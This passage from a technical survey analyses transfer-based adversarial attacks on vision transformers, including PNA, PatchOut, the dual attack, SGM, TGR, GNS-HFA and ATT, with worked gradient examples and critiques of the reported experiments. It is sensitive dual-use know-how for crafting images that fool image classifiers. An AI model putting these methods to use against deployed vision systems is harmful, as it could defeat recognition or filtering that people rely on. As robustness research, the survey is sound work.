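Suppose an attention head has two tokens of one feature each, z = (1, 0), and every weight matrix is 1, so the queries, keys and values all equal the tokens. The first token's scores are 1 · 1 = 1 and 1 · 0 = 0, and the softmax turns them into the attention row (0.731, 0.269). The first output is 0.731 · 1 + 0.269 · 0 = 0.731. The table splits the derivatives of this output into the two parts.

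| Derivative of the first output with respect to | Through the values | Through the attention weights | True derivative | PNA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First token | 0.731 | +0.393 | 1.124 | 0.731 |
| Second token | 0.269 | −0.197 | 0.072 | 0.269 |

The middle column follows from the formula for the scores. The gradient is 0.731 · (1 − 0.731) = 0.197 at the first score and 0.269 · (0 − 0.731) = −0.197 at the second. The first score is z₁², whose derivative is 2 at z₁ = 1, so it adds 2 · 0.197 = 0.393 to the derivative for the first token. The second score is z₁z₂, whose derivative with respect to z₂ is 1, so it adds −0.197 to the derivative for the second token.

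Raising the second token has two opposite effects on the first output. The token contributes more, but it also takes attention weight from the first token, which has the larger value. These effects mostly cancel, but PNA includes only the first. If z₂ rises from 0 to 0.1, the output rises by 0.009, while PNA predicts 0.027.

The true gradient and the PNA gradient can have opposite signs. With z = (2, 0), the true derivative with respect to the second token is −0.053, but PNA gives +0.018. If these tokens were pixel values and the loss rose with the output, BIM would lower the second one and PNA would raise it, which is the wrong direction for this surrogate. PNA can therefore improve transfer only if the part of the gradient it discards transfers poorly to other models.

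### The eight-path experiment

Wei and colleagues tested this by attacking ViT-B/16 with ten steps of BIM at ε = 16 on 2,000 ImageNet images. They divided the model's twelve attention blocks into three groups (1–4, 5–8 and 9–12) and either kept or skipped the attention gradient in each group, for eight combinations in total. The average success rate on other models was lowest (29.92%) when the attack kept the gradient in all three groups, as ordinary BIM does, and highest (42.47%) when it skipped the gradient in all three. Success generally fell as the attack used more of the attention gradient.

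The eight attacks use the same surrogate, images, budget and forward pass, and differ only in which gradients they keep. The experiment therefore shows that the attention gradient causes lower transfer in this setting. With 2,000 images, a difference of 12 points is too large to be due to chance.

The exact size of the gain is less clear. Elsewhere, the same paper again reports 42.47% for PNA alone, this time explicitly against ViT targets, but gives a BIM baseline of 26.97%, which makes the gain 15.5 points instead of 12.6. The repeated 42.47% also suggests that the eight-path average covers only ViT targets, so it may not apply to transfer between ViTs and CNNs. Against ordinary CNNs, PNA raised BIM's success rate from 10.6% to 18.8%.

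The experiment lacks a control that removes a similar amount of gradient from somewhere else, such as the MLPs, and it does not control for the size of the perturbation. Wei and colleagues found that adding a loss term that favours larger perturbations within the same budget improves transfer on its own. If PNA's gradients keep the same sign from step to step more often than BIM's, its perturbations will be larger, and some of the gain may come from that.

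### Why skipping the gradient might help

Wei and colleagues argue that attention has properties highly specific to each model, which an attack using the full gradient can exploit. PNA must instead rely on the features that the tokens carry, which other models are more likely to share. They also argue that PNA weakens interactions between patches, which would help because perturbations whose parts interact strongly tend to transfer worse.

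They did not test either explanation separately. The eight-path experiment measures only the final success rate, which would rise under both. One could test the claim about model-specific attention by computing the two parts of the gradient on the surrogate and checking which aligns better with the target's gradient. If the claim is right, the part through the attention weights should align worse.

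The interaction argument has some basis in the formula. With A fixed, a head's output is a weighted sum of the values, so the effects of changing two tokens add up, whereas when A can change, the effect of one token depends on the others. But this applies only to the gradient that PNA follows. The surrogate still processes the finished image with its normal attention, so patches can interact there as before. Wei and colleagues did not measure the interactions in PNA's perturbations.

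One of the paper's own comparisons counts against the interaction argument. It included the attack by Wang, Ren and colleagues, which penalises interactions directly and had worked well between CNNs. On ViT surrogates, this attack beat BIM by only about 0.9 points on average against transformers and 0.3 points against ordinary CNNs. If strong interactions were the main reason attacks on ViTs transfer poorly, penalising them should have helped more. However, the penalty was designed on CNNs and may have done little to reduce interactions in a ViT.

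### PNA and the Skip Gradient Method

*Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes PNA as an adaptation of the Skip Gradient Method (SGM) to ViTs. Both methods change only the backward pass, but they weaken the gradient in different places. The table shows how much of the gradient each method keeps at each part of a ViT layer, where γ is SGM's decay factor.

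| Part of the layer | Ordinary gradient | SGM | PNA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skip connections | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MLP | 1 | γ | 1 |
| Attention module, through the values | 1 | γ | 1 |
| Attention module, through the attention weights | 1 | γ | 0 |

With γ = 0, SGM still lets some gradient reach the pixels of a ResNet through the skip connections, but it blocks all of the gradient in a ViT that classifies from the class token. This is because the class token is connected to the patches only through the attention modules. PNA can remove all of the gradient through the attention weights and still let some reach the pixels, because it keeps the route through the values.

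In a small experiment, *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* ran BIM on ViT-B, removed the gradient through different modules in the last layers, and tested the examples on VGG-19, a CNN. Removing the gradient through self-attention improved transfer more than removing it through the MLP, and removing both improved it most. However, the best result was only 2.3 points above ordinary BIM, and the experiment removed the gradient through whole attention modules, including the values. Like Wei and colleagues, the paper suggests that attention captures more model-specific features, but it describes this as speculation.

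The same paper combined the two methods on ViT-B, using 5,000 images at ε = 16. These are the average success rates, in percent, on seven CNNs and three transformer-based models:

| Attack | CNN targets | Transformer-based targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 10.0 | 16.8 |
| PGD with SGM | 12.9 | 21.9 |
| PNA | 20.7 | 39.7 |
| PNA with SGM | 30.5 | 50.7 |

In the paper, each attack used its original settings, so the gap between PGD and PNA may include other differences, such as momentum. The last two rows differ only in SGM, which added about 10 points against both groups of targets. SGM must therefore reduce something that hurts transfer and that PNA leaves in place, either in the MLPs or in the gradient through the values.

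### Other surrogates

Zhang and colleagues tested PNA on the same four surrogates as Wei and colleagues, using 1,000 images at ε = 16. Besides ViT-B/16, these were PiT-B, which reduces its number of tokens by pooling, CaiT-S/24, a deeper model that adds the class token only in its later layers, and Visformer-S, which mixes convolution with attention. All three attacks in their comparison used momentum. The table averages their results over seven other transformers and four ordinary CNNs:

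| Surrogate | MI-FGSM, transformers | SGM, transformers | PNA, transformers | MI-FGSM, CNNs | SGM, CNNs | PNA, CNNs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16 | 49.9 | 58.9 | 62.8 | 29.0 | 27.8 | 38.8 |
| PiT-B | 36.7 | 61.6 | 63.9 | 32.0 | 44.1 | 54.6 |
| CaiT-S/24 | 70.1 | 81.5 | 79.2 | 43.7 | 46.4 | 52.1 |
| Visformer-S | 42.5 | 37.3 | 54.9 | 40.8 | 37.4 | 52.1 |

PNA beat momentum alone in all 44 combinations of surrogate and target behind these averages, so the benefit is not limited to ViT-B/16 or BIM. The gain ranges from 8 points (CaiT-S/24 to CNNs) to 27 points (PiT-B to transformers). PNA also fooled its own surrogate at least 99.7% of the time, even though its gradient is inaccurate for that model.

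SGM was less consistent. It did slightly worse than momentum alone when transferring from ViT-B/16 to CNNs, and worse in both columns when transferring from Visformer-S. This fits the view that the gradient through the values is useful and that SGM loses some of it. But SGM beat PNA when transferring from CaiT-S/24 to six of the seven other transformers, so PNA is not always the better choice, even for attacks on ViTs.

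PNA raised success against CNNs by 8 to 23 points, but for every surrogate it raised success against other transformers slightly more. The gap between the two kinds of target therefore grew a little, from 21 to 24 points for ViT-B/16. The attention gradient seems to be specific to the individual surrogate rather than common to ViTs, which is closer to what Wei and colleagues propose. If PNA removed something that ViTs share and CNNs lack, it should have helped most against CNNs. PNA can't be used for transfer from CNNs to ViTs, because a CNN surrogate has no attention weights to hold constant.

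Zhang and colleagues' attack supports the finding that the attention weights are the most harmful part of the gradient. It shrinks the gradient at several places in each layer and deletes the most extreme entries. When they applied it to one place at a time on ViT-B/16, treating the attention weights gave the largest gain and treating the MLPs the smallest, about one point. With only the attention weights treated, the attack succeeded 67.4% of the time on eight transformers (including the surrogate) and 38.1% of the time on the CNNs. PNA, which removes the attention gradient entirely, did about as well, with 67.4% and 38.8% when averaged in the same way.

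### Limits of the attention gradient as an explanation

In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran several attacks on ViT-B, each modifying the same five of the twelve blocks. They recorded the average gradient reaching the attention maps and the success rate on other models. Momentum alone succeeded 50.9% of the time. PNA, which sets this gradient to zero, succeeded 60.6% of the time, and two attacks that make it almost zero reached 62.7% and 63.2%. But their own method, which randomly reweights the attention maps in the forward pass, reached 80.3% with a gradient well above zero.

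They conclude that a smaller attention gradient can improve transfer but that the relationship is not linear. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they had chosen the five blocks to suit it. Even so, PNA combined with the other two parts of Wei and colleagues' attack, which randomly sample patches and favour larger perturbations, averaged only 68.8% on the same targets in their main experiment. Removing more attention gradient therefore does not explain why the random reweighting worked so much better.

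That combined attack also gained much less on some surrogates. It added 17.9 points over momentum alone from ViT-B and 10.7 from PiT-T, a small pooling model, but only about 4 from CaiT-S and from DeiT-B, a ViT trained with a teacher model. It even cut success on CaiT-S itself from 98.8% to 88.2%. PNA alone barely affected success on CaiT-S/24 in Zhang and colleagues' tests, so the sampling or the extra loss term more likely caused that drop. The small gains are therefore weak evidence against PNA itself, but they show that good results on ViT-B do not guarantee similar gains on other ViTs.

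Some later attacks block the attention gradient in only part of the network. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attack on Vision Transformer* (Ming, Ren and colleagues, 2024) blocks it in the deep layers and only rescales the gradients in the shallow ones. They reason that attention in the deep layers encodes complex interactions between tokens, and that the perturbation overfits to these interactions. In the eight-path experiment, however, BIM did best with the attention gradient blocked in every layer. The two results are compatible if rescaling removes most of the harm in the shallow layers. But Ming and colleagues also changed how the attack selects patches, so their overall improvement of 10.1% over earlier attacks does not show how much blocking only the deep layers contributed.

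## Updating random subsets of patches, and the combined attack

The dual attack, which Wei and colleagues built for transformers, combines PNA with two other components. PatchOut perturbs and updates only a random subset of the image's patches at each step, and a loss term favours larger perturbations within the budget.

### How PatchOut works

BIM adds the whole perturbation δ to the image at every step and updates all of it. PatchOut changes this as follows:

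1. It divides the image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and picks T of them at random, normally 130.
2. It builds a mask M, equal to 1 at every pixel of the chosen patches and 0 elsewhere, and feeds the surrogate the image x + M ⊙ δ, where ⊙ multiplies value by value. The other 66 patches appear unperturbed, but the attack keeps their part of δ for later steps.
3. It computes the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to δ. This gradient is zero on the 66 hidden patches, because the mask multiplies them by zero.
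4. It moves δ by 1.6 in the direction of the gradient's sign and clips it to the budget of 16.
5. It draws a new subset and repeats, for ten steps in total. The finished image carries all of δ, with no mask.

With the extra loss term, the objective is

max over δ of J(f(x + M ⊙ δ), y) + λ‖δ‖₂,  with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where f is the surrogate, ‖δ‖₂ is the length of the whole perturbation (the square root of the sum of its squared values) and λ = 0.1 sets the weight of the term.

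PatchOut needs one gradient per step, the same as BIM. Its mask acts on the image rather than inside the model, so it could also run on a CNN surrogate, although Wei and colleagues tested it only on transformers.

They compare PatchOut to dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that the remaining parts don't depend on them. An attack on the whole image can produce a perturbation whose patches work only in a combination that may be specific to the surrogate. Under PatchOut, any two patches appear together in only 44% of the steps, so each patch has to raise the loss alongside a changing set of others. Zhang and colleagues class PatchOut as an input transformation, like DI. Ming and colleagues later replaced the random choice of patches with a mask based on the image's content.

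The method also fits the interaction theory from Wang, Ren and colleagues, because a perturbation whose parts work separately should depend less on those parts reinforcing each other. Wei and colleagues did not measure interactions, so the connection is only plausible.

Because the surrogate never processes the complete perturbation during the attack, the finished image may fool it less reliably. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the dual attack fooled its own ViT surrogate 95.3% of the time, while eight of the nine other transformer-specific attacks did so at least 99.3% of the time.

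### The ten-patch experiment

Wei and colleagues took the idea from Xie and colleagues' finding that varied inputs improve transfer, and tested it in a small experiment on ViT-B/16. They optimised a perturbation on ten random patches, about 5% of the image, then repeated this with further sets of ten and added the perturbations together. For comparison, they also optimised a perturbation on the whole image at once. On seven other transformers, the summed ten-patch perturbations had a higher average success rate than the whole-image ones.

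This supports the claim that varied subsets reduce overfitting, at least between transformers. The targets included no CNNs, so transfer to them was not tested. The experiment could stack many small perturbations, but PatchOut has only ten steps, so ten patches per step are far too few.

### Choosing the number of patches

Wei and colleagues tried seven values of T with the L2 term switched off, and T = 130 gave the highest success rate on other transformers. Over ten steps, the attack selects each patch 10 · T/196 times on average, and it never selects a given patch with probability (1 − T/196)¹⁰. Each selection moves a pixel value by 1.6, so the average number of selections limits how far pixel values can move on average.

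| T | Average selections per patch | Patches never selected | Largest possible average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.5 | 59% | 0.8 |
| 40 | 2.0 | 10% | 3.3 |
| 70 | 3.6 | 1.2% | 5.7 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 0.1% | 8.2 |
| 130 | 6.6 | under 0.01% | 10.6 |
| 160 | 8.2 | almost none | 13.1 |
| 196 | 10 | none | 16 |

With T = 10, more than half of the image stays clean and the rest barely changes. With T = 196, PatchOut is the same as BIM. With T = 130, the attack updates every patch several times, each time together with a different set of other patches.

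The last column also shows why PatchOut tends to produce smaller perturbations than BIM. With T = 130, a pixel value can reach the limit of 16 only if the attack selects its patch at all ten steps, which happens for about 1.6% of patches. If the gradient signs are as steady as under BIM, the perturbation will be about a third smaller. PatchOut still transferred better than BIM, so larger perturbations are unlikely to explain its gain. The smaller perturbations may have raised the best T, however. A step size of 2.4 instead of 1.6 would have removed most of the difference, and a smaller T might then have done better. Wei and colleagues do not report such a test.

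They chose T by measuring success against the target models, which a real attacker could not do. They chose the weight λ with a similar sweep over five values between 0.001 and 10, with T fixed at 130. The competing attacks kept their original settings, which their designers had mostly chosen for CNN surrogates. These choices give the dual attack some advantage in the comparisons below.

### The term that favours larger perturbations

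The budget limits each pixel value separately, so two perturbations can both stay within ε = 16 but have very different L2 lengths. Changing four values by 6.4 each gives an L2 length of 12.8, while changing them by 16 each gives 32. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* found that transfer correlated with the L2 length, not with the largest change to any value. Increasing the L2 length while holding the largest change at 0.1, on a scale of 0 to 1, made the examples transfer better.

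The gradient of the full objective with respect to δ has two parts:

M ⊙ ∇J + λ · δ/‖δ‖₂

The second part pushes each value further in the direction it has already moved. It is weak on a selected patch. If all 150,528 values had changed by the same amount, it would contribute 0.1/388, or about 0.00026, to each. It can reverse the direction of a step only where the loss gradient is smaller than this contribution and points back towards the original image.

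On a hidden patch, the first part of the gradient is zero, so the second part decides the direction. The attack keeps only the sign, so even this tiny gradient produces a full step of 1.6. The published pseudocode leaves out the sign, but without it PatchOut would not reduce to BIM at T = 196. Suppose the attack selects a patch at steps 1, 2 and 4, and the loss gradient for one of its pixel values is positive each time. With PatchOut alone, the perturbation to that value after each step is 1.6, 3.2, 3.2 and 4.8. With the L2 term, it also grows at step 3 and ends at 6.4.

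The L2 term therefore largely removes PatchOut's disadvantage. Once the attack first selects a patch, that patch's values can change at every later step, and the largest possible average change rises from 10.6 to about 15.2. If this is right, the term should help PatchOut more than it helps BIM.

### The contribution of each component

Wei and colleagues tested the components separately on 2,000 images, with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate. The table gives average success rates in percent.

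| Components | Transformers | Ordinary CNNs | Adversarially trained CNNs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (BIM) | 26.97 | 10.63 | 5.50 |
| PatchOut | 34.92 | 12.55 | 7.07 |
| L2 term | 37.79 | 16.55 | 10.00 |
| PNA | 42.47 | 18.75 | 10.97 |
| PatchOut and L2 term | 48.82 | 24.55 | 14.67 |
| PNA and L2 term | 49.69 | 22.36 | 13.54 |
| All three | 59.15 | 36.23 | 23.87 |

The BIM baseline is again the 26.97% that differs from the 29.92% of the eight-path experiment.

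PNA is the most useful single component against all three groups of targets. Although the L2 term is not specific to transformers, it comes second, ahead of PatchOut. PatchOut alone adds 8 points against transformers but only 2 against ordinary CNNs, so it improves transfer between the families only slightly.

The results for the combined attacks agree with the argument about hidden patches. The L2 term raised success against ordinary CNNs by 5.9 points when added to BIM and by 12.0 points when added to PatchOut. Against transformers, the gains were 10.8 and 13.9 points. Adding the term to PNA raised success by less than adding it to BIM, with gains of 3.6 points against ordinary CNNs and 7.2 against transformers. One possible reason is that PNA's gradients already keep steadier signs and so produce larger perturbations, which leaves less room for the term to increase them. The paper doesn't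 report the perturbation sizes needed to check this.

The table omits only the combination of PNA and PatchOut without the L2 term. Testing it would have shown whether PatchOut helps PNA by varying the patches or only once the L2 term has made up for PatchOut's smaller steps. Adding PatchOut to PNA and the L2 term gains 9.5 points against transformers and 13.9 against ordinary CNNs, so PatchOut helps far more in the full attack than alone.

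Against transformers, the three separate gains sum to 34 points, close to the full attack's gain of 32. Against both groups of CNNs, the full attack gained about 60% more than the sum of the separate gains. The components clearly reinforce each other there, but part of this may come from the low starting point. When only 10.63% of examples transfer, many others may be too far from the target's decision boundary for a modest improvement to push them across it.

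PatchOut with the L2 term also beat PNA with the L2 term against both groups of CNNs, by 2.2 and 1.1 points. Neither PatchOut nor the L2 term uses attention. So a good part of the improvement in transfer from ViTs to CNNs comes from components that one could in principle apply to a CNN surrogate to improve transfer to ViTs.

### Comparison with attacks designed for CNNs

For their main comparison, Wei and colleagues made adversarial examples on four surrogates: ViT-B/16, PiT-B, CaiT-S/24 and Visformer-S. They used one image from each ImageNet class, with ε = 16 and ten steps. The targets were eight transformers, four ordinary CNNs and three adversarially trained CNNs. When a surrogate was also a target, they left out its results against itself.

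Transferable Adversarial Perturbations (TAP), one of the competing attacks, pushes the surrogate's intermediate features away from those of the clean image and smooths the perturbation. Self-Ensemble, the only competitor designed for ViTs, applies the classifier to the class token after every layer and attacks all the resulting predictions together. The table shows success rates averaged over each group of targets.

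| Attack | Transformers | Ordinary CNNs | Adversarially trained CNNs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 20.6 | 18.8 | 13.0 |
| BIM | 26.2 | 14.2 | 6.2 |
| MI-FGSM | 49.1 | 35.6 | 21.5 |
| DI | 45.6 | 29.0 | 14.7 |
| TI | 20.9 | 20.8 | 17.8 |
| SI | 38.4 | 26.7 | 16.8 |
| SGM | 52.3 | 31.7 | 15.6 |
| Interaction penalty | 27.1 | 14.5 | 6.4 |
| TAP | 33.9 | 23.9 | 10.0 |
| ATA | 2.6 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
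| Self-Ensemble | 32.2 | 15.0 | 7.0 |
| Dual attack | 58.7 | 42.6 | 22.4 |

The dual attack had the highest success rate against all 15 targets, but its lead over the next best attack varied by target. It beat SGM by 6.4 points and momentum by 9.6 on transformers. Against the adversarially trained CNNs, it beat momentum by only 0.9 points, which could be due to chance.

Wei and colleagues attribute the poor results of TI and ATA to assumptions that hold only for CNNs. TI assumes translation invariance, and ATA assumes that models agree on which regions of an image are important. This explains ATA's results better than TI's, because TI beat BIM against ordinary CNNs and almost tripled BIM's success against adversarially trained ones. If TI's blur only damaged the ViT's gradient, the examples should have transferred worse to every target. The blur may also remove patterns that transformers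 share and CNNs ignore, but the paper doesn't test this.

The choice of surrogates put Self-Ensemble at a disadvantage. It needs a class token at many layers, but some transformers, such as PiT-B and Visformer-S, have one at only a few layers or at none.

Of the older attacks, SGM did best against transformers and momentum did best against CNNs. Wei and colleagues explain SGM's result by saying that it favours low-level information, which matters for both kinds of model.

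### Momentum in the comparison

Wei and colleagues built most of these attacks, including DI, TI, SI and SGM, on BIM, which has no momentum, whereas later work usually builds them on MI-FGSM, which does. Momentum alone raised BIM's success by 23 points against transformers and 21 points against ordinary CNNs, more than the gap between the dual attack and DI or SI. The table therefore probably overstates the dual attack's lead over the attacks used in practice. The dual attack also ran without momentum, so the comparison is even-handed in one sense, but it might gain less from momentum because its L2 term already keeps its steps steady.

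They tested this by combining the dual attack with momentum and with SGM. In the SGM version, the decay factor of 0.5 reduces the gradient through the MLPs. These are the average success rates:

| Attack | Transformers | Ordinary CNNs | Adversarially trained CNNs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MI-FGSM | 49.10 | 35.63 | 21.53 |
| MI-FGSM with dual attack | 59.70 | 48.79 | 30.13 |
| SGM | 52.28 | 31.73 | 15.64 |
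| SGM with dual attack | 63.48 | 52.31 | 31.37 |

The dual attack improves both methods against every group of targets, by 9 to 21 points. When both attacks use momentum, its lead over MI-FGSM on the adversarially trained CNNs grows from 0.9 to 8.6 points.

According to the paper, ViT-B/16 was the only surrogate in this experiment, yet the MI-FGSM and SGM rows match, to the second decimal, the averages over all four surrogates in the main comparison. Either the description is wrong or the two rows with the dual attack come from a different set of surrogates, in which case the gains would partly reflect the change of surrogate.

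On either reading, momentum adds at most a point to the dual attack when the targets are transformers. The dual attack alone reached 58.67% over the four surrogates and 59.15% from ViT-B/16. Momentum added at least 6 points against each group of CNNs. SGM added 4 to 5 points against transformers and at least 7 against CNNs. The larger gains against CNNs suggest that the dual attack leaves some overfitting that mainly reduces transfer to them. *PNA-PatchOut*, the code published by Wei, Chen and colleagues, has plain, momentum and SGM versions of the attack, but none that combines momentum and SGM.

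### The remaining gap between families

Over the four surrogates, the dual attack tripled BIM's success rate against ordinary CNNs, from 14.2% to 42.6%, and more than doubled it against transformers, from 26.2% to 58.7%. The ratio of the transformer rate to the CNN rate fell from 1.8 to 1.4, but the difference between them grew from 12 to 16 percentage points.

Wei and colleagues conclude that the features and built-in biases of transformers and CNNs may differ less than expected. A 42.6% transfer rate does require the two families to share some weaknesses, but a better attack can find those weaknesses without showing how much the families have in common overall. In the same table, every method except FGSM, TI and ATA did clearly better against transformers than against CNNs, and ATA failed against both. All the surrogates were transformers, so the results don't cover transfer from CNNs to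 transformers. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Image and Video Transformers* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extended the work to video classifiers.

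## Reducing extreme token gradients

PNA removes the branch of the surrogate's gradient that passes through the attention weights. Later attacks, from 2023 on, mostly keep every branch but shrink or delete particular entries of the gradient as it passes back through the layers. Some also alter the image before computing the gradient, which makes it harder to tell how much of their success comes from editing the gradient.

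### Token Gradient Regularization

Variance tuning, which Wang and He developed on CNNs, stabilizes the gradient at the input image. Zhang and colleagues argued that this is not enough for a ViT, because the gradient can still vary widely across tokens inside the network. They attributed much of this variance to a few tokens with extreme gradients. These extremes tend to reflect unstable features of the surrogate, so an attack that follows them overfits to it.

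Their attack, Token Gradient Regularization (TGR, 2023), edits the gradient at three places in every layer:

- **The attention map.** The gradient has one entry for each pair of tokens in each head. TGR finds the most extreme entry at either end, sets the whole row and column of each to zero, and multiplies everything else by 0.25.
- **The layer that computes queries, keys and values (QKV).** Here the gradient has one entry per token in each channel, a channel being one position in the token's vector. In each channel, TGR sets the two extreme entries to zero and multiplies the others by 0.75.
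- **The MLP.** TGR does the same as in the QKV layer, but with a factor of 0.25.

With 197 tokens, this deletes about 1% of the entries in a channel and about 2% of those in an attention head.

Zhang and colleagues rank tokens by the magnitude of their gradients and remove the top and bottom one, but it is slightly unclear what counts as "extreme". If magnitude means absolute value, the bottom gradient is already close to zero, and removing it would change almost nothing. In the example below, the extremes are instead the highest and lowest signed values, which fits the aim of reducing variance. The example shows one channel of an MLP gradient with six tokens. Suppose that the gradient for some pixel value is the sum of the six entries.

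| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Token 6 | Sum | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original gradient | 2.0 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −1.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.929 |
| Multiplied by 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.075 | 0.025 | −0.05 | −0.3 | −0.025 | 0.075 | 0.058 |
| Extremes set to zero | 0 | −0.075 | 0.025 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.025 | −0.125 | 0.001 |

Tokens 1 and 5 dominate the original gradient, and the sum is positive, so an ordinary attack would raise the pixel's value. TGR lowers it because three of the four remaining tokens have negative gradients. As with PNA, this may be the wrong direction for the surrogate.

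The scaling step cuts the variance by a factor of 16 without changing which tokens dominate, so lower variance alone does not mean that the attack depends less on a few tokens. The scaling still affects the attack because it favours the gradient through the skip connections, much as SGM does.

### Evidence for the variance argument

Zhang and colleagues measured the gradient variance inside ViT-B/16 on 100 images. With MI-FGSM, the variance was 7.5 in the deepest third of the network and 70.9 in the shallowest, because it builds up during backpropagation. The average variance was 38.7 for MI-FGSM, 19.1 for variance tuning and 4.4 for TGR, and the attacks with lower variance transferred better to other models. This is a correlation across three attacks, and part of TGR's low variance comes from multiplying the gradient by 0.25.

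Varying k, the number of extreme tokens removed at each end, is a better test. Transfer improved when Zhang and colleagues raised k from 0, where presumably only the scaling remains, to 1, but it fell once k exceeded 3. Removing extreme tokens therefore does help, but only in small numbers.

In the ablation on ViT-B/16, the three parts of TGR together raised average success from 56.2% to 73.6% on transformers (including the surrogate), from 29.0% to 42.7% on ordinary CNNs and from 19.5% to 29.3% on adversarially trained ones. Of the three parts, editing the attention map helped most. The MLP part added only about a point alone, but 3.9 points on transformers once the other two were in place. Each part combines scaling with deletion, so these results do not separate the effects of scaling and deletion.

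Averaged over four surrogates, TGR beat PNA by 8.8 percentage points on other transformers and by 6.2 points on seven CNNs. The gain on CNNs ranged from 1.6 points with CaiT-S/24 as the surrogate to 11.5 with PiT-B. Variance tuning came close to TGR on CNNs for two surrogates, with success rates of 36.0% against 36.9% from ViT-B/16 and 44.8% against 46.3% from CaiT-S/24, but it trailed by 7 to 9 points on transformers. Variance tuning also needs about 21 gradients per step, while TGR needs one.

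TGR also works on networks without attention. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same editing to the feature maps of a ResNet, the resulting adversarial examples fooled Inception-ResNet-v2 67.6% of the time, compared with 50.8% for MI-FGSM and 58.6% for variance tuning. Variance tuning did better against adversarially trained CNNs.

### Mild gradients and the frequency step

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, argued that PNA and TGR are too coarse because they treat a whole attention layer or MLP in one way, while channels within a layer differ in how they affect transfer. They also argued that TGR deletes the wrong entries. In their view, large gradients give an attack its strength, and overfitting comes mainly from channels with smaller, "mild" gradients, which an attack can shrink with little loss of strength.

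Their Gradient Normalization Scaling (GNS) works on the gradients of the queries, keys and values. It first computes μₗ, the average absolute gradient in channel l, and then the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these averages over all channels. A channel counts as mild if μₗ < μ + u·σ, with u = 1 as the standard setting. In mild channels, GNS changes each entry g to

g · tanh(|g − μ| / σ)

Suppose μ = 1 and σ = 0.5. An entry of 3 hardly changes, because tanh(4) is almost 1, while an entry of 1.1 shrinks to 0.22. An entry of −1.1 also hardly changes, because it is far from μ. As printed, the formula shrinks positive entries near μ but not negative entries of the same size. This difference doesn't follow from the argument about mild gradients.

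The main evidence for the argument is an experiment on ViT-B/16 in which Zhu and colleagues removed either the mild or the extreme gradients. Removing the mild ones gave higher success at every threshold they tried. However, the threshold u sorts whole channels, whereas TGR deletes single tokens within each channel. Mild channels and extreme tokens could both harm transfer, so the result does not refute TGR. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) later built on the finding with an attack that scales ViT gradients channel by channel.

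The other half of the method, High-Frequency Adaptation (HFA), changes the input. At each step it makes 20 copies of the image, adds noise, and converts each into frequency components with a discrete cosine transform. It multiplies the components by random factors and by a mask that rises from ¼ at the lowest frequencies to 1 at the highest, converts the copies back into images and averages their gradients. Zhu and colleagues chose this mask because heatmaps suggested that a ViT (CaiT-S/24) relies more on high frequencies than a ResNet-101. Shao and colleagues had concluded nearly the opposite from their filtering experiment.

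GNS-HFA beat TGR by 9.7 points on transformers and 20.4 on CNNs at ε = 16. The transformer figure includes attacks on the surrogate, where neither method has room to improve. Excluding them raises the gap to 11.1 points. The paper's headline gains of 33.54% and 42.05% are larger because they average over nine competitors, including weak ones such as BIM and PGD.

The main experiments never test GNS and HFA separately, but two results suggest that HFA accounts for much of the improvement. Changing u from −1 to 1 should increase the share of channels that GNS shrinks from a small minority to a large majority, yet the success rate changed by less than three points on every target. And SSA, an older frequency-based attack designed for CNNs, beat TGR by nearly 10 points on CNN targets in the same tests, although it did worse than TGR on transformers. Varying the image's frequencies seems to help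 mostly against CNNs. HFA also uses 20 gradients per step, which gives it an advantage over TGR unrelated to frequency.

### Adaptive Token Tuning

Ming and colleagues criticised TGR on similar grounds, arguing that the largest token gradient may belong to an important feature and that setting it to zero discards information the attack could use. Their attack, Adaptive Token Tuning (ATT, 2024), instead multiplies the largest entry by γ = 0.5. In the attention map, it also multiplies the other entries in the same row or column by γ.

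They proved that this still reduces the variance. If the largest of n entries is g* and the mean is ḡ, the variance falls by

((1 − γ)/n) · g* · [(1 + γ)g* + ((1 − γ)/n)g* − 2ḡ]

which is positive as long as g* is far above the mean. For the six tokens in the example, g* = 2 and ḡ = 0.05, so the reduction is 0.167 × 3.067 = 0.511 and the variance falls from 0.929 to 0.418. The proof concerns variance only, and Ming and colleagues acknowledge that the link between lower variance and better transfer has no theoretical support.

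ATT also adjusts the factor from layer to layer. In layer l, it is

γ + λ · (1 − √(Φₗ / Φₗ₊₁))

where Φₗ is the variance of the token gradients in that layer. The attack works backwards from the last layer, and if the variance jumps between two layers, the factor shrinks to compensate. At the chosen λ = 0.01 the correction is very small. Even a fourfold jump changes the factor only from 0.50 to 0.49. Larger values of λ smoothed the variance more but did not always improve transfer, which is further evidence that variance alone does not determine transfer.

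Ming and colleagues chose how many deep layers ATT blocks the attention gradient in for each surrogate, based on the success rate on the targets. The choice made little difference. Across all the settings they tried, average success changed by about one percentage point or less for three of the surrogates and by less than two points for CaiT-S/24. On Visformer-S, not blocking the gradient in any layer worked best. The improvement must therefore come mainly from the scaling and from the way ATT selects patches.

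For that selection, ATT replaces PatchOut's random choice with a guided one. It computes an importance score c between 0 and 1 for each patch with Grad-CAM, using the second-to-last layer. At step t of T, it turns the score into

cₜ = 1 − (t/T)(1 − c)

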